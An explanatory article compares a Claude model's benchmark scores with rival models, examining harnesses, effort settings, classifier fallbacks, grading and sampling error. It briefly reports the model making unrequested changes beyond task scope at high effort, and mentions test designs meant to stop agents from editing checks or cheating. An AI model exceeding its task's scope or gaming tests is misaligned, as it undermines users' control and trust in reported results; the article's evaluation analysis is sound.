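# Claude Opus 5 benchmark results compared with Claude Fable 5 and rival models

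## The models, the scores and how to read them

Claude Opus 5 is a large language model, a program that writes text and code and can operate other software. The American company Anthropic released it on 24 July 2026. Its price per token, a fragment of a word, was set at half that of Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model Anthropic offered to the general public. Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 in nine of the fourteen comparisons between them in Anthropic's summary table of test results.

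Anthropic claimed less than that count might suggest. Its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, says the model "comes close to the frontier intelligence" of Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document published with the model to report its capability and safety tests, says Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. That phrase comes from a summary of tests for catastrophic risk, where it supports the conclusion that Opus 5 adds little danger. Capability there includes building cyberattacks and running long biology projects without supervision, and neither has a row in the summary table. Elsewhere in the same summary, Anthropic calls Opus 5 comparable to Fable 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some. These statements are compatible, but each read alone would suggest a different ranking.

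### The models and their prices

The comparison focuses on six models. Prices are in dollars per million tokens. Input tokens are what the user sends, and output tokens are what the model writes, including its intermediate reasoning.

| Model | Maker | Release in 2026 | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | $10 | $50 |
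| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June, restricted access | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9 July | $5 | $30 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | $3 | $15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July | $5 | $25 |

Opus 4.8 is the direct predecessor of Opus 5, and Anthropic sold it at the same price. In its launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that access to Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without the safeguards intervening, and Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform effectively alike in those sessions.

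Many of Anthropic's tables give a score for Mythos 5 but none for Fable 5. Using the Mythos 5 score for Fable 5 seems fair for ordinary coding or office work, but it can be misleading in biology or computer security, where a Fable 5 customer would often get an answer from a weaker model.

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's leading model at the time and the main rival in these comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the launch price in the table above. Four weeks after Opus 5 appeared, OpenAI cut the price to a promotional rate of $4 for input and $20 for output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) dates the cut to 21 August and states that the rate will last until at least 21 November. Sol had cost the same as Opus 5 for input and more for output, but after the cut it cost less for both.

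Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. Outsiders can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it themselves, and Moonshot promised the download by 27 July. Anthropic's table does not include Kimi K3. Moonshot conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall.

All of this describes the field in late July 2026. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and Artificial Analysis's page *Claude Opus 5* now marks Opus 5 as deprecated.

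### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. OSWorld 2.0, for example, gives a model a live Ubuntu desktop and up to 500 mouse and keyboard actions per task. The score is the share of tasks the model completes on the first attempt.

The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, passes on its actions and returns the results. It can affect scores greatly. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Anthropic measured 29.6% for Opus 5 working from the image alone and 83.0% when the harness let it run code and crop the image. Bugs in a harness can also affect scores. Anthropic found that its harness for GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, had been needlessly cutting off files of more than 100 pages. Scores rose significantly after the fix, and Anthropic re-ran its earlier models.

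Customers can also choose an effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks and acts before it finishes. Opus 5 has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models from many developers, ran all five on GDPval-AA, its test of professional office work. Its *Opus 5* (2026) reports a 407-point gap between the best and worst settings, and the model wrote around eight times as many tokens at max as at low. Most of Anthropic's headline figures come from max. The default for Opus 4.8 was high, so a customer who doesn't change the setting may get weaker performance than the table shows, and pay less.

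A model can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers repeat the tasks and average the results. Anthropic's standard is five trials, but it ran the 108 office and web tasks in Toolathlon three times each. Opus 5 averaged 80.6% on Toolathlon, but it solved 87.0% of the tasks at least once and only 73.1% all three times. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who can check the result and try again, and the lower one to someone running an unattended process.

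Opus 5 and Fable 5 both have safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that flag dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them. The classifiers on Opus 5 let it look for security flaws in source code but block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic associates more with attackers. Classifiers can also flag harmless requests. Fable 5's are stricter, and Anthropic expects the cybersecurity classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

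If a fallback is set up, a blocked request goes to another model, normally Opus 4.8, and the result still counts under the first model's name. Since the launch of Opus 5, biology requests that Fable 5's classifiers block go to Opus 5 instead. When Moonshot AI ran Fable 5 on a coding test called SWE Marathon, 35% of the tasks triggered a fallback, and Moonshot warned that this may have lowered the score. Anthropic's figure for everyday use was under 5% of sessions. Benchmarks for the strongest models lean towards hard technical work, which is more likely to trigger the classifiers.

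### The summary table

The table below condenses the system card's table and adds who ran the tests on Opus 5. Figures are percentages, except for the two marked Elo. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons of two models' work, and the gap between two ratings indicates how often the higher-rated model should win.

| Test and task | Opus 5 run by | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
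|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: larger software repairs | Anthropic | 79.2 | 69.2 | 80 | 64.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: repairs in nine languages | Anthropic | 89.5 | 84.4 | 86.6 | – |
| SWE-bench Multimodal: repairs using screenshots | Anthropic | 59.4 | 38.4 | 54.1 | – |
| DeepSWE v1.1: long programming tasks | Anthropic | 68.8 | 59.0 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (Main): mergeable code changes | Cognition | 53.4 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 47.5 |
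| Frontier-Bench v0.1: technical work in a terminal | Harbor | 43.3 | 21.1 | 33.8 | 34.4 |
| BrowseComp: obscure facts on the web | Anthropic | 90.8 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 90.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools: expert questions | Anthropic | 56.3 | 49.8 | 56.5 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Anthropic | 64.7 | 57.9 | 63.9 | – |
| OSWorld 2.0: operating a desktop | Anthropic | 70.6 | 55.7 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
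| HealthBench Professional: clinical tasks | Anthropic | 59.8 | 57.4 | 66.0 (Mythos 5) | 60.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2: professional documents (Elo) | Artificial Analysis | 1861 | 1593 | 1747 | 1736 |
| AA-Briefcase: long office projects (Elo) | Artificial Analysis | 1720 | 1346 | 1574 | 1505 |
| AutomationBench: business workflows | Zapier's leaderboard | 26.0 | 17.0 | 17.4 | 18.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1: grid puzzles | ARC Prize | 97.5 | 92.5 | – | 97.5 |
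| ARC-AGI-2: harder grid puzzles | ARC Prize | 90.4 | 72.1 | – | 92.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions | ARC Prize | 30.2 | 1.5 | – | 7.8 |

Opus 5 beats Opus 4.8 in all seventeen rows. Against the other two models the count runs as follows.

| Opus 5 compared with | Leads | Ties | Trails | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Four of Opus 5's five deficits against Fable 5, and one of its nine leads, are smaller than one percentage point. On Frontier-Bench, which has 74 tasks, Anthropic treated a gap of about 1.4 points between two effort settings as noise. If gaps under a point count as ties, Opus 5 has eight leads, five ties and one clear deficit against Fable 5. That deficit is in the health row, where the comparison figure is from Mythos 5.

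Even so, counting rows is only a rough way to compare the models. SWE-bench supplies three of the seventeen rows and the ARC puzzles another three, so related tests carry extra weight. Anthropic chose the list, which leaves out cybersecurity, where Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 is stronger. Fable 5 is missing scores only for the three ARC rows, so a record score on them doesn't show how Fable 5 would have done.

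The effort setting also varies between scores. Anthropic gives max effort as the standard for Opus 5, but the ARC-AGI-3 score comes from high effort and the FrontierCode score from medium.

### Who ran the tests

Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the system card, and it names no outside tester for nine of the seventeen rows. These runs are most useful for comparing one Claude model with another, because the company can use the same harness, grader and number of trials for each. It does not always keep conditions the same, though. On OfficeQA, a test on old Treasury documents, Opus 5 ran with its public safeguards on and the comparison models ran without them, which, if anything, put Opus 5 at a disadvantage.

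In five of the nine rows, an earlier Claude model did at least some of the grading, and the choice of grader can affect scores. DRACO is a research-report benchmark outside the summary table, and its creators found that changing the grader could move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. Anthropic's in-house scores may therefore rank its own models correctly but be of little use for comparing them with OpenAI's.

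Several outside organizations tested Opus 5 before its release. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, ran and scored FrontierCode. Harbor supplied the Frontier-Bench results in the table. Artificial Analysis ran its two office-work tests, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC puzzles, verified the results on its own three tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's hacking ability on simulated networks, but the table doesn't include those results.

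Results from these testers carry more weight, mainly because the developer does not mark its own work. Some of them also use tasks that the public, and presumably the developer, cannot see. For example, on the Legal Agent Benchmark, made by the legal software company Harvey, Anthropic measured a complete-success rate of 23.58% for Opus 5 on the public tasks, while Harvey measured 11.7% on tasks it had held back. Prior exposure to the public tasks is one possible reason for the gap, but probably not the main one, because Opus 5 met almost the same share of individual marking criteria in both runs (93.7% and 94.1%). Harder or longer held-back tasks, or the different tools in the two harnesses, could also produce this pattern.

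ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes its missing ARC-AGI-3 score at max effort to the short early-access testing window. Some testers also have ties to Anthropic. The customer testimonials in the launch post include one about FrontierCode and Devin, Cognition's own coding agent, and another about Zapier's leaderboard.

The table gives little sign that Anthropic's own runs favor Opus 5. The model leads Fable 5 in five of the nine rows Anthropic tested itself, and in four of the five rows from outside testers that include a Fable 5 score. In the fifth, it trails by a tenth of a point. Anthropic still chose which tests to put in the table, and outside testers cannot correct for that choice.

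Anthropic took the figures for rival models from their makers' publications or from benchmark leaderboards. Sol has five scores in the nine in-house rows, and all five match the table OpenAI published on 9 July. Those rows compare one company's run of its own model with another's. They can show that two models score about the same or that a gap is wide, but a lead of less than a point means almost nothing.

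The leader on BrowseComp depends on which configurations are compared. With one agent each, Opus 5 leads Sol by 90.8 to 90.4. OpenAI also reports 92.2 for four copies of Sol working together, and Anthropic reports 93.6 for a team of ten Opus 5 agents. OpenAI warns that its HealthBench Professional scores are not comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 and OpenAI both cite the scoring method in the benchmark's paper, so the mismatch may have narrowed since that warning. Even so, the 0.7-point difference between the two models on this benchmark is weak evidence that either is better.

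After a release, anyone with an account can test the public product, with its safeguards in place, without asking the developer. These tests are the most likely to catch a weakness that the launch material missed, though the people who run them sometimes have a stake in the results. After Opus 5 set the record on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI returned to the benchmark and reported that Sol could beat that score. The Decoder attributed the change to the harness, because OpenAI used its own interface, which preserved Sol's reasoning from one step to the next, while the official set-up had discarded it after each action. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes a standard harness from one that uses such provider features.

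Test conditions also change after launch. Anthropic notes that effort settings may have changed slightly in the public product since it computed the score for MCP Atlas, a tool-use test, so some results may not be exactly reproducible. The benchmarks change too. Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5 an overall score of 61 in July and now lists it at 44, but it rebuilt the index from different tests in between, so the drop is not evidence that the model got worse.

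## Frontier-Bench: a clear lead on long technical tasks

Of the benchmarks that Anthropic's summary table reports as percentages, Frontier-Bench shows the widest gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5, at 43.3% to 33.8%. Opus 5 led in Harbor's runs, in Anthropic's own, and on a revised version of the test released in August. The size of its lead is less certain, because the margin over GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the harness, and part of the margin over Fable 5 probably comes from Fable 5's safety classifiers, which often passed its work to an older model.

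### What the test asks for

Frontier-Bench v0.1 consists of 74 tasks that a model carries out in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. The team behind the earlier Terminal-Bench tests released it in July 2026 and has since renamed it Terminal-Bench 3.0. They wanted a harder test because strong models had bunched together near the top of the old one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%, a gap of 4.9 points. On Frontier-Bench, the team measured a gap of 12.7 points between the same two models.

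Much of the work is not ordinary programming. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test, sorts the tasks into seven domains: science, software, machine learning, operations, security, hardware and media. The tasks include computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design (CAD) and formal proofs, which are written so that a program can check every step. According to Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, a median task has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code. The model might hand in a database snapshot, a circuit design or a musical score.

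The model works inside a container, an isolated software environment. After each attempt, Harbor's software copies the results into a second container, where a checking program passes or fails them. This separation keeps the model from editing the tests to make bad work pass. Each model attempts every task five times, for 370 attempts in all, and its score is the share that pass. Models can use the open internet, but their instructions forbid looking up solutions to the task. The team calls that instruction "surprisingly effective".

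Before accepting a task, reviewers confirm that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. They also instruct agents to cheat on it and see whether any succeed. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) reports that a check of the released set still found a few tasks nobody could solve as written, because the checker expected something the instructions did not ask for or the time limit was too short.

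Faults of this kind tend to lower scores without changing the ranking much. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in the older Terminal-Bench 2.0. After the repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order barely changed (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means no change).

In one Frontier-Bench task that Anthropic highlights, the model receives a drawing of a machine part and has to write code that rebuilds it as a 3D model in FreeCAD, an open-source design program. The set-up deliberately gave the model no way to look at the drawing, so Opus 5 wrote a computer vision program to work out the part's geometry from the raw pixels, and then rebuilt it. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 succeeded repeatedly, while no competing model with the same set-up solved the task in five attempts.

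That is an impressive way to work around a missing tool, and a user who leaves an agent to work alone would want this persistence. But this is only one task, and Anthropic chose it. Passing all five attempts at a single task adds only about 1.4 points to the average (100 divided by 74), so a nine-point lead has to come from many tasks. A customer with a technical drawing would also normally let the model see it.

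### Harbor's runs and Anthropic's runs

Harbor, which hosts the benchmark with the Laude Institute, ran the test on Opus 5 around the model's release, and Anthropic then ran it too. The figures in the summary table are Harbor's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sponsored the project, so the funding gives no obvious reason to expect bias towards any one of them.

| Model | Harbor's score | Harness in Harbor's run | Anthropic's score, all in mini-SWE-agent |
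|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 43.3% | mini-SWE-agent (as listed on the leaderboard) | 44.4% at xhigh, about 43% at max |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | Codex | 37.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | Claude Code | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | Claude Code | 18.7% |

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and Mini-SWE-agent is a small open-source harness that belongs to neither company. Harbor therefore tested Sol and Fable 5 inside their makers' products, which is close to how customers use them, but the leaderboard lists Opus 5 in different software. Anthropic ran every model in the same harness on the same infrastructure, which allows a cleaner comparison of the models.

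Opus 5 leads Sol by 8.9 points in Harbor's outside test. The lead is smaller in Anthropic's own test, at 6.9 points with each model at its best effort setting and about 5.5 with both at max. Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 is similar in both tests, at 9.5 points in Harbor's, and 10.7 at best settings or about 9.3 at max in Anthropic's. Opus 5 more than doubles Opus 4.8's score in both tests, as Anthropic claims, though only just in Harbor's.

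Some of the 3.1-point rise in Sol's score may be due to chance rather than mini-SWE-agent. The leaderboard gives most scores on this test a margin of about ±1.6 points. If that is one standard error, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of about 2.3 points even when the set-up stays the same. The other models also show no consistent effect. Fable 5 scored the same in both sets of runs, and Opus 4.8 did slightly worse in mini-SWE-agent.

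On the previous version of the test, the same harness appeared to lower an OpenAI model's score. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares OpenAI's figure of 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the roughly 81% that Anthropic measured in mini-SWE-agent. The Claude models in the same chart scored between 0.9 and 3.8 points higher in Anthropic's runs than in the figures OpenAI reported. Anthropic's choice of harness did not favor Opus 5 over Sol on Frontier-Bench, although that chart alone might have suggested it would.

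A harness can also change a model's reasoning effort. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* notes that some harnesses set or adjust it in ways an outside evaluator cannot correct or even see. In Harbor's records, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote more text and took fewer actions per attempt than OpenAI's models did, but each family ran in its own maker's harness, so the difference could come from the model or the harness.

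The lead also shrinks at lower effort settings. At high effort, Opus 5 scored 39% in Anthropic's runs while writing 19% fewer output tokens. That still beats the best results for Fable 5 and Sol in the same harness, although the 1.5-point lead over Sol is too small to mean much. At low effort, Opus 5 scored 25%, better than Opus 4.8 but well behind Fable 5 and Sol.

### How much Fable 5 lost to its classifiers

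In Anthropic's runs, safety classifiers intervened in 26% of Fable 5's trials (about 96 of 370) and 4% of Opus 5's (about 15 of 370). Each trial is one attempt at one task. Opus 4.8 took over the blocked requests, so roughly a quarter of the trials behind Fable 5's 33.7% include work by a much weaker model. Sol never triggered a classifier in this test, so its score includes no work by a substitute model.

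Anthropic does not report how the blocked trials scored, but a little arithmetic gives a sense of what could be at stake. Fable 5's overall score is a weighted average of two groups of trials:

0.74 × (average on unblocked trials) + 0.26 × (average on blocked trials) = 33.7

If the blocked trials scored 18.7%, Opus 4.8's average over the whole test, they contributed 4.9 of the 33.7 points. The other 28.8 points would have come from the unblocked 74% of trials, which must have averaged about 39%. If the blocked trials all failed, the unblocked ones averaged about 45.5%.

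A fair comparison needs the same treatment for Opus 5, starting from its best score of 44.4%.

| Assumed score on blocked trials | Fable 5, unblocked trials | Opus 5, unblocked trials |
|---|---|---|
| 18.7%, the average for Opus 4.8 | about 39% | about 45.5% |
| 0% | about 45.5% | about 46% |

Opus 5 still leads Fable 5 by six or seven points under the first assumption. Under the second, the two are almost level, and Fable 5 would be slightly ahead with both models at max effort.

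These figures describe how Fable 5 may have done on the tasks its classifiers did not block, so none of them is a corrected score. Those tasks are not a random selection, because the blocked ones are more likely to involve security or biology, where Fable 5 might do better or worse than it does elsewhere. Anthropic says the classifiers flagged 42% of Fable 5's calls, which are requests to the model for the next step. If that is a share of all its calls, the affected trials were longer than average, and perhaps harder.

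Using 18.7% for the fallback trials is also a guess. Opus 4.8 averaged that score when it did all 74 tasks from the start, but in a fallback it may take over a job that Fable 5 has half finished. It could do better than usual if Fable 5 started well, or worse if Fable 5 took an approach that Opus 4.8 would not have chosen. If the blocked trials averaged more than Fable 5's published score of 33.7%, its average on the rest would be below that score, so even 39% is not a lower bound.

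Anthropic's account of Frontier-Bench doesn't include a score for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. That score would largely show how much the safeguards lower Fable 5's result. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 in Anthropic's harness. The 3.7-point gap is consistent with the safeguards having a real but moderate effect, but the effect may differ on Frontier-Bench, where the tasks are different and the scores are much lower.

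The published 33.7% is still the relevant number for buyers choosing a model, since Fable 5 comes with the classifiers. But it is a poor guide to whether Opus 5 is the more capable underlying model.

### How much 74 tasks can show

The score also depends on luck in the choice of tasks. If the 74 tasks were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error would estimate how much the score varies from sample to sample. It equals the standard deviation of the model's task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Task scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most about 0.5. The standard error is therefore at most about 0.5/√74 = 0.058, or roughly 6 percentage points.

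The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because a model can score between 0 and 1 on a task, such as 0.4 for passing two of five attempts. With the full 6 points, a 95% interval around 43.3% would run from about 32% to 55%.

That is far wider than the ±1.6 on the leaderboard. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* describes the leaderboard's margins as run-to-run variance, meaning how much a score would change if the same model tried the same tasks again. Running every task a hundred times would shrink that margin almost to nothing, but it would not show how the model would do on a 75th task.

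Opus 5 and Fable 5 attempted the same tasks, so a sample with many very hard tasks lowers both scores and changes the gap between them much less. The more strongly their task scores are correlated, the more of this error cancels. If the errors were independent, the difference between the two models' scores would have a standard error of about 8 points, and a lead of 9.5 would prove little. With a correlation of 0.5 between their task scores, the standard error would fall to about 5.6 points, and with 0.7 to about 4.4.

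Those correlations are only examples. Getting the real figure would require subtracting Fable 5's score from Opus 5's on each of the 74 tasks and finding the standard error of the differences. Without those per-task differences, the lead over Fable 5 looks likely to be real, but its size is uncertain by several points either way. The lead over Sol in Anthropic's runs is smaller and so less secure.

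The tasks are not a random sample either. During review, frontier agents attempted each task and maintainers pushed for more difficulty. If those agents ran on models such as Fable 5 and Sol, the review may have removed tasks those models solved easily, which would give a slight advantage to a model released after the selection.

### The current leaderboard and later versions

The published figure for Opus 5 has changed slightly since July. Snorkel AI's *Why Frontier Agents Fail Real Engineering Work* (2026) gave 43.5% in August, and the leaderboard now lists 42.7%, a difference of about three attempts out of 370. Opus 5 still ranks first on the leaderboard, ahead of Sol at 34.6% and Fable 5 at 34.1%, but the list includes no model released after mid-August.

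By then the team had moved on to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks. According to Terminal-Bench, some models had been running out of time or computing power, so the new version allows eight hours for every task and raises the limits on processor and memory use. The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Of those eight, two had become too easy, two had publicly available solutions, two provoked refusals, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The changes were large enough that the team reran the models instead of carrying over the old results.

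| Model | Frontier-Bench (Terminal-Bench 3.0) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Harness on 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 53.9% | Claude Code |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1% | 44.5% | Claude Code |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 37.3% | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | Claude Code |

A higher score on 4.0 does not mean that a model improved, because the test changed and, for Opus 5, so did the harness. Comparing models within the new column is more useful. Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by 9.4 points with both in Claude Code, so the harness can't explain that lead. Opus 5 also ran at xhigh, one step below Fable 5's max.

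Refusals still complicate the comparison because they account for many of the remaining errors in 4.0. A Fable 5 run made after 24 July might also include some work by Opus 5, which has handled Fable 5's blocked biology requests since then. All 66 tasks come from the original 74, some in revised form, so this is a better-controlled repeat of the first result rather than an independent one.

Sol gained far less from the new version than Opus 5 or Fable 5 did, and Opus 5's lead over Sol doubled to 16.6 points. The longer time limits may have suited Opus 5 and Fable 5 better. Opus 4.8 is also a Claude model but gained as little as Sol, so who made the model does not explain the difference in gains.

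Opus 5 now ranks sixth on Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, which its successor, Opus 5.5, leads with 64.8%. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* reports separate runs that include newer models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is first at 67.2%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 64.1%. Artificial Analysis also lists a version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but updated programs for checking the answers.

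## CursorBench and other coding tests: a near tie with Fable 5

Opus 5 clearly beat Fable 5 on Frontier-Bench, where much of the work is science or engineering. On tests of ordinary software work, such as fixing bugs and adding features, the two models mostly score within a point of each other, though Opus 5 leads by more than a point on two versions of SWE-bench. Fable 5's best score doesn't beat Opus 5's by a full point on any of these software tests.

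### CursorBench 3.2

At launch, Anthropic said that Opus 5 at max effort came within 0.5% of Fable 5's peak score on CursorBench 3.2, at half the cost per task. Cursor, the code-editor company that makes and runs the test, lists Fable 5 at 70.5% and Opus 5 at 70.0%, both at max effort. Anthropic's 0.5% matches the gap in percentage points. In relative terms, Opus 5 scored 0.7% lower.

Cursor ran both models at all five effort settings, which gives a better comparison than the two peaks alone.

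| Effort setting | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 5's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 70.0% | 70.5% | −0.5 |
| Xhigh | 69.3% | 68.4% | +0.9 |
| High | 66.7% | 66.5% | +0.2 |
| Medium | 64.3% | 65.2% | −0.9 |
| Low | 62.8% | 62.1% | +0.7 |

Opus 5 scores higher than Fable 5 at three of the five settings and averages 66.6% to Fable 5's 66.5%. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, so these scores don't establish that either model is better. Opus 5 has a much larger lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 62.3% at max, slightly below Opus 5's score at low. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 67.2%, 2.8 points behind Opus 5's best. That difference may be real, but Cursor's table doesn't include the margins of error needed to check.

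The tasks come from real sessions between Cursor's own engineers and a coding agent. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares an earlier version of the test with public benchmarks. The median CursorBench task changed 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 lines for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The requests were shorter, with a median of 390 characters against 1,185 to 3,055. Cursor has since added problems on code review, planning, following instructions and using tools, so the medians for version 3.2 may be different.

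In one sample task, an engineer complains that a job ended with the error "failed after 3 attempts" even though the second and third attempts had succeeded. The model gets this complaint, a pointer to the code and the production logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in esbuild, a tool that converts newer code into an older form. The converted code kept the error from the first attempt and raised it again after later attempts had worked. A model that studies only the retry loop in the original source could easily miss the bug.

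Epoch AI describes the published figure as a correctness score. Cursor says it also measures code quality, efficiency and how the agent behaves during a session. The test is internal, so outsiders can't rerun it or check the marking. Keeping it private should help stop the answers from leaking into training data, but related material has still leaked. Cursor now notes that a rival model, Grok 4.5, was accidentally trained on an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size. In March, Cursor had written that using its own sessions avoided the problem of leaks completely.

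Cursor also has commercial interests in the results. Its product runs models from Anthropic and other developers, and it trains its own competing Composer models, whose progress it tracked with CursorBench during training. Composer 2.5 scored only 56.1%, so the test doesn't obviously favor Cursor's own models. Anthropic's launch post quotes a customer who places Opus 5 "just under Fable 5" on CursorBench and looks forward to its use in Cursor. These ties call for some caution when comparing models from different companies, but they give Cursor no obvious reason to favor one Claude model over the other.

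A bigger limitation is that the tasks reflect how one company's engineers work. The table also doesn't show how many of Fable 5's tasks went to Opus 4.8 after a classifier intervened, though ordinary product code should trigger the classifier less often than Frontier-Bench's tasks did.

In October, Cursor released CursorBench 4.0, which added longer problems in areas such as investigation, refactoring and managing jobs. Cursor lists Opus 5 at 46.6% on that version, behind Fable 5.1 at 51.8% and Opus 5.5 at 57.8%. Opus 5's score fell from 70.0% because the tasks are harder. Sol fell further, to 41.7%, so Opus 5's lead over it grew to 4.9 points. Cursor doesn't list Fable 5, so it can't be compared with Opus 5 on the harder tasks.

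Cursor then revised some of the instruction-following problems and gave agents more time. At the start of December, Cursor's ranking for the resulting version, 4.1, had Google's Gemini 4 Neon first at 65.4%, followed by Fable 5.2 at 61.3% and Opus 5.5 at 58.1%. Opus 5 was no longer listed.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

Most coding benchmarks check only whether the code works, which can overstate how useful a model is. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found this problem in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Project maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that agents from mid-2024 to mid- or late 2025 wrote and that passed the benchmark's tests. METR adds that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

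Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept a model's code change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. The model receives the code, a short request, and the project's rules on testing, formatting and style.

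The grader checks whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it passes the project's build and style checks. It also checks the quality of the code and of any tests the model wrote. Some of these checks use hidden tests. The grader evaluates the model's own tests by running them on the unfixed code, where they should fail. A separate scope check can limit which files the model may change and how many lines it may add, and sometimes a language model judges whether the edits stayed in the right part of a file.

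The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would not merge a change that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Other patches get a weighted score for the criteria they meet, including less serious ones such as readability.

The grading can be strict. One task asked for a new logging function to handle every warning in a C++ project. For warnings that ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. Users would have seen the right text, but the patch failed a blocker because it assumed that the function would always write to the same place, an assumption that a later change to the function could break.

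Version 1.1, used for Opus 5, also gives zero to runs that Cognition flags for unfair internet use, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the main set in the original results and 46.5% in version 1.1.

### Opus 5's FrontierCode scores

The headline scores cover the main set, the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition ran each model five times at every effort setting and reported the best setting. Opus 5 scored 53.4% and Fable 5 scored 53.5%. Over 500 runs, that 0.1-point difference equals half of one perfect run, so this is a tie. Sol scored 47.5%, about six points lower. Epoch AI notes that Cognition used different harnesses for different models, which may account for some of that gap.

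Anthropic also gives scores for the extended set of all 150 tasks. If every task counts equally, a model's score on the 50 easiest tasks is roughly three times its extended score minus twice its main score.

| Model | Main set, 100 hardest | Extended set, all 150 | Implied score on the 50 easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.4% | 63.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 60.6% | 86.8% |
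| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | 59.6% | 85.8% |

Opus 5's lead comes entirely from the harder tasks. On the easier ones it seems to do no better than its predecessor, and perhaps slightly worse. The last column is approximate for Sol and Opus 4.8, because the effort setting at which each scores highest may differ between the two sets. Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort on both.

Opus 5 scores higher with more effort on CursorBench, but on FrontierCode its score declines above high effort. Anthropic explains that at these higher settings the model tends to make more changes than the task requires, such as refactoring nearby code. The grader penalizes these changes even when they are improvements. When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task, Opus 5 recovered its performance on most of the affected tasks. The published scores come from runs without that instruction.

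Anthropic concludes that the decline is not primarily a limitation of the model. The experiment supports part of this, because it shows that Opus 5 can keep a change small when told to. A team could add that instruction to its project guidelines once.

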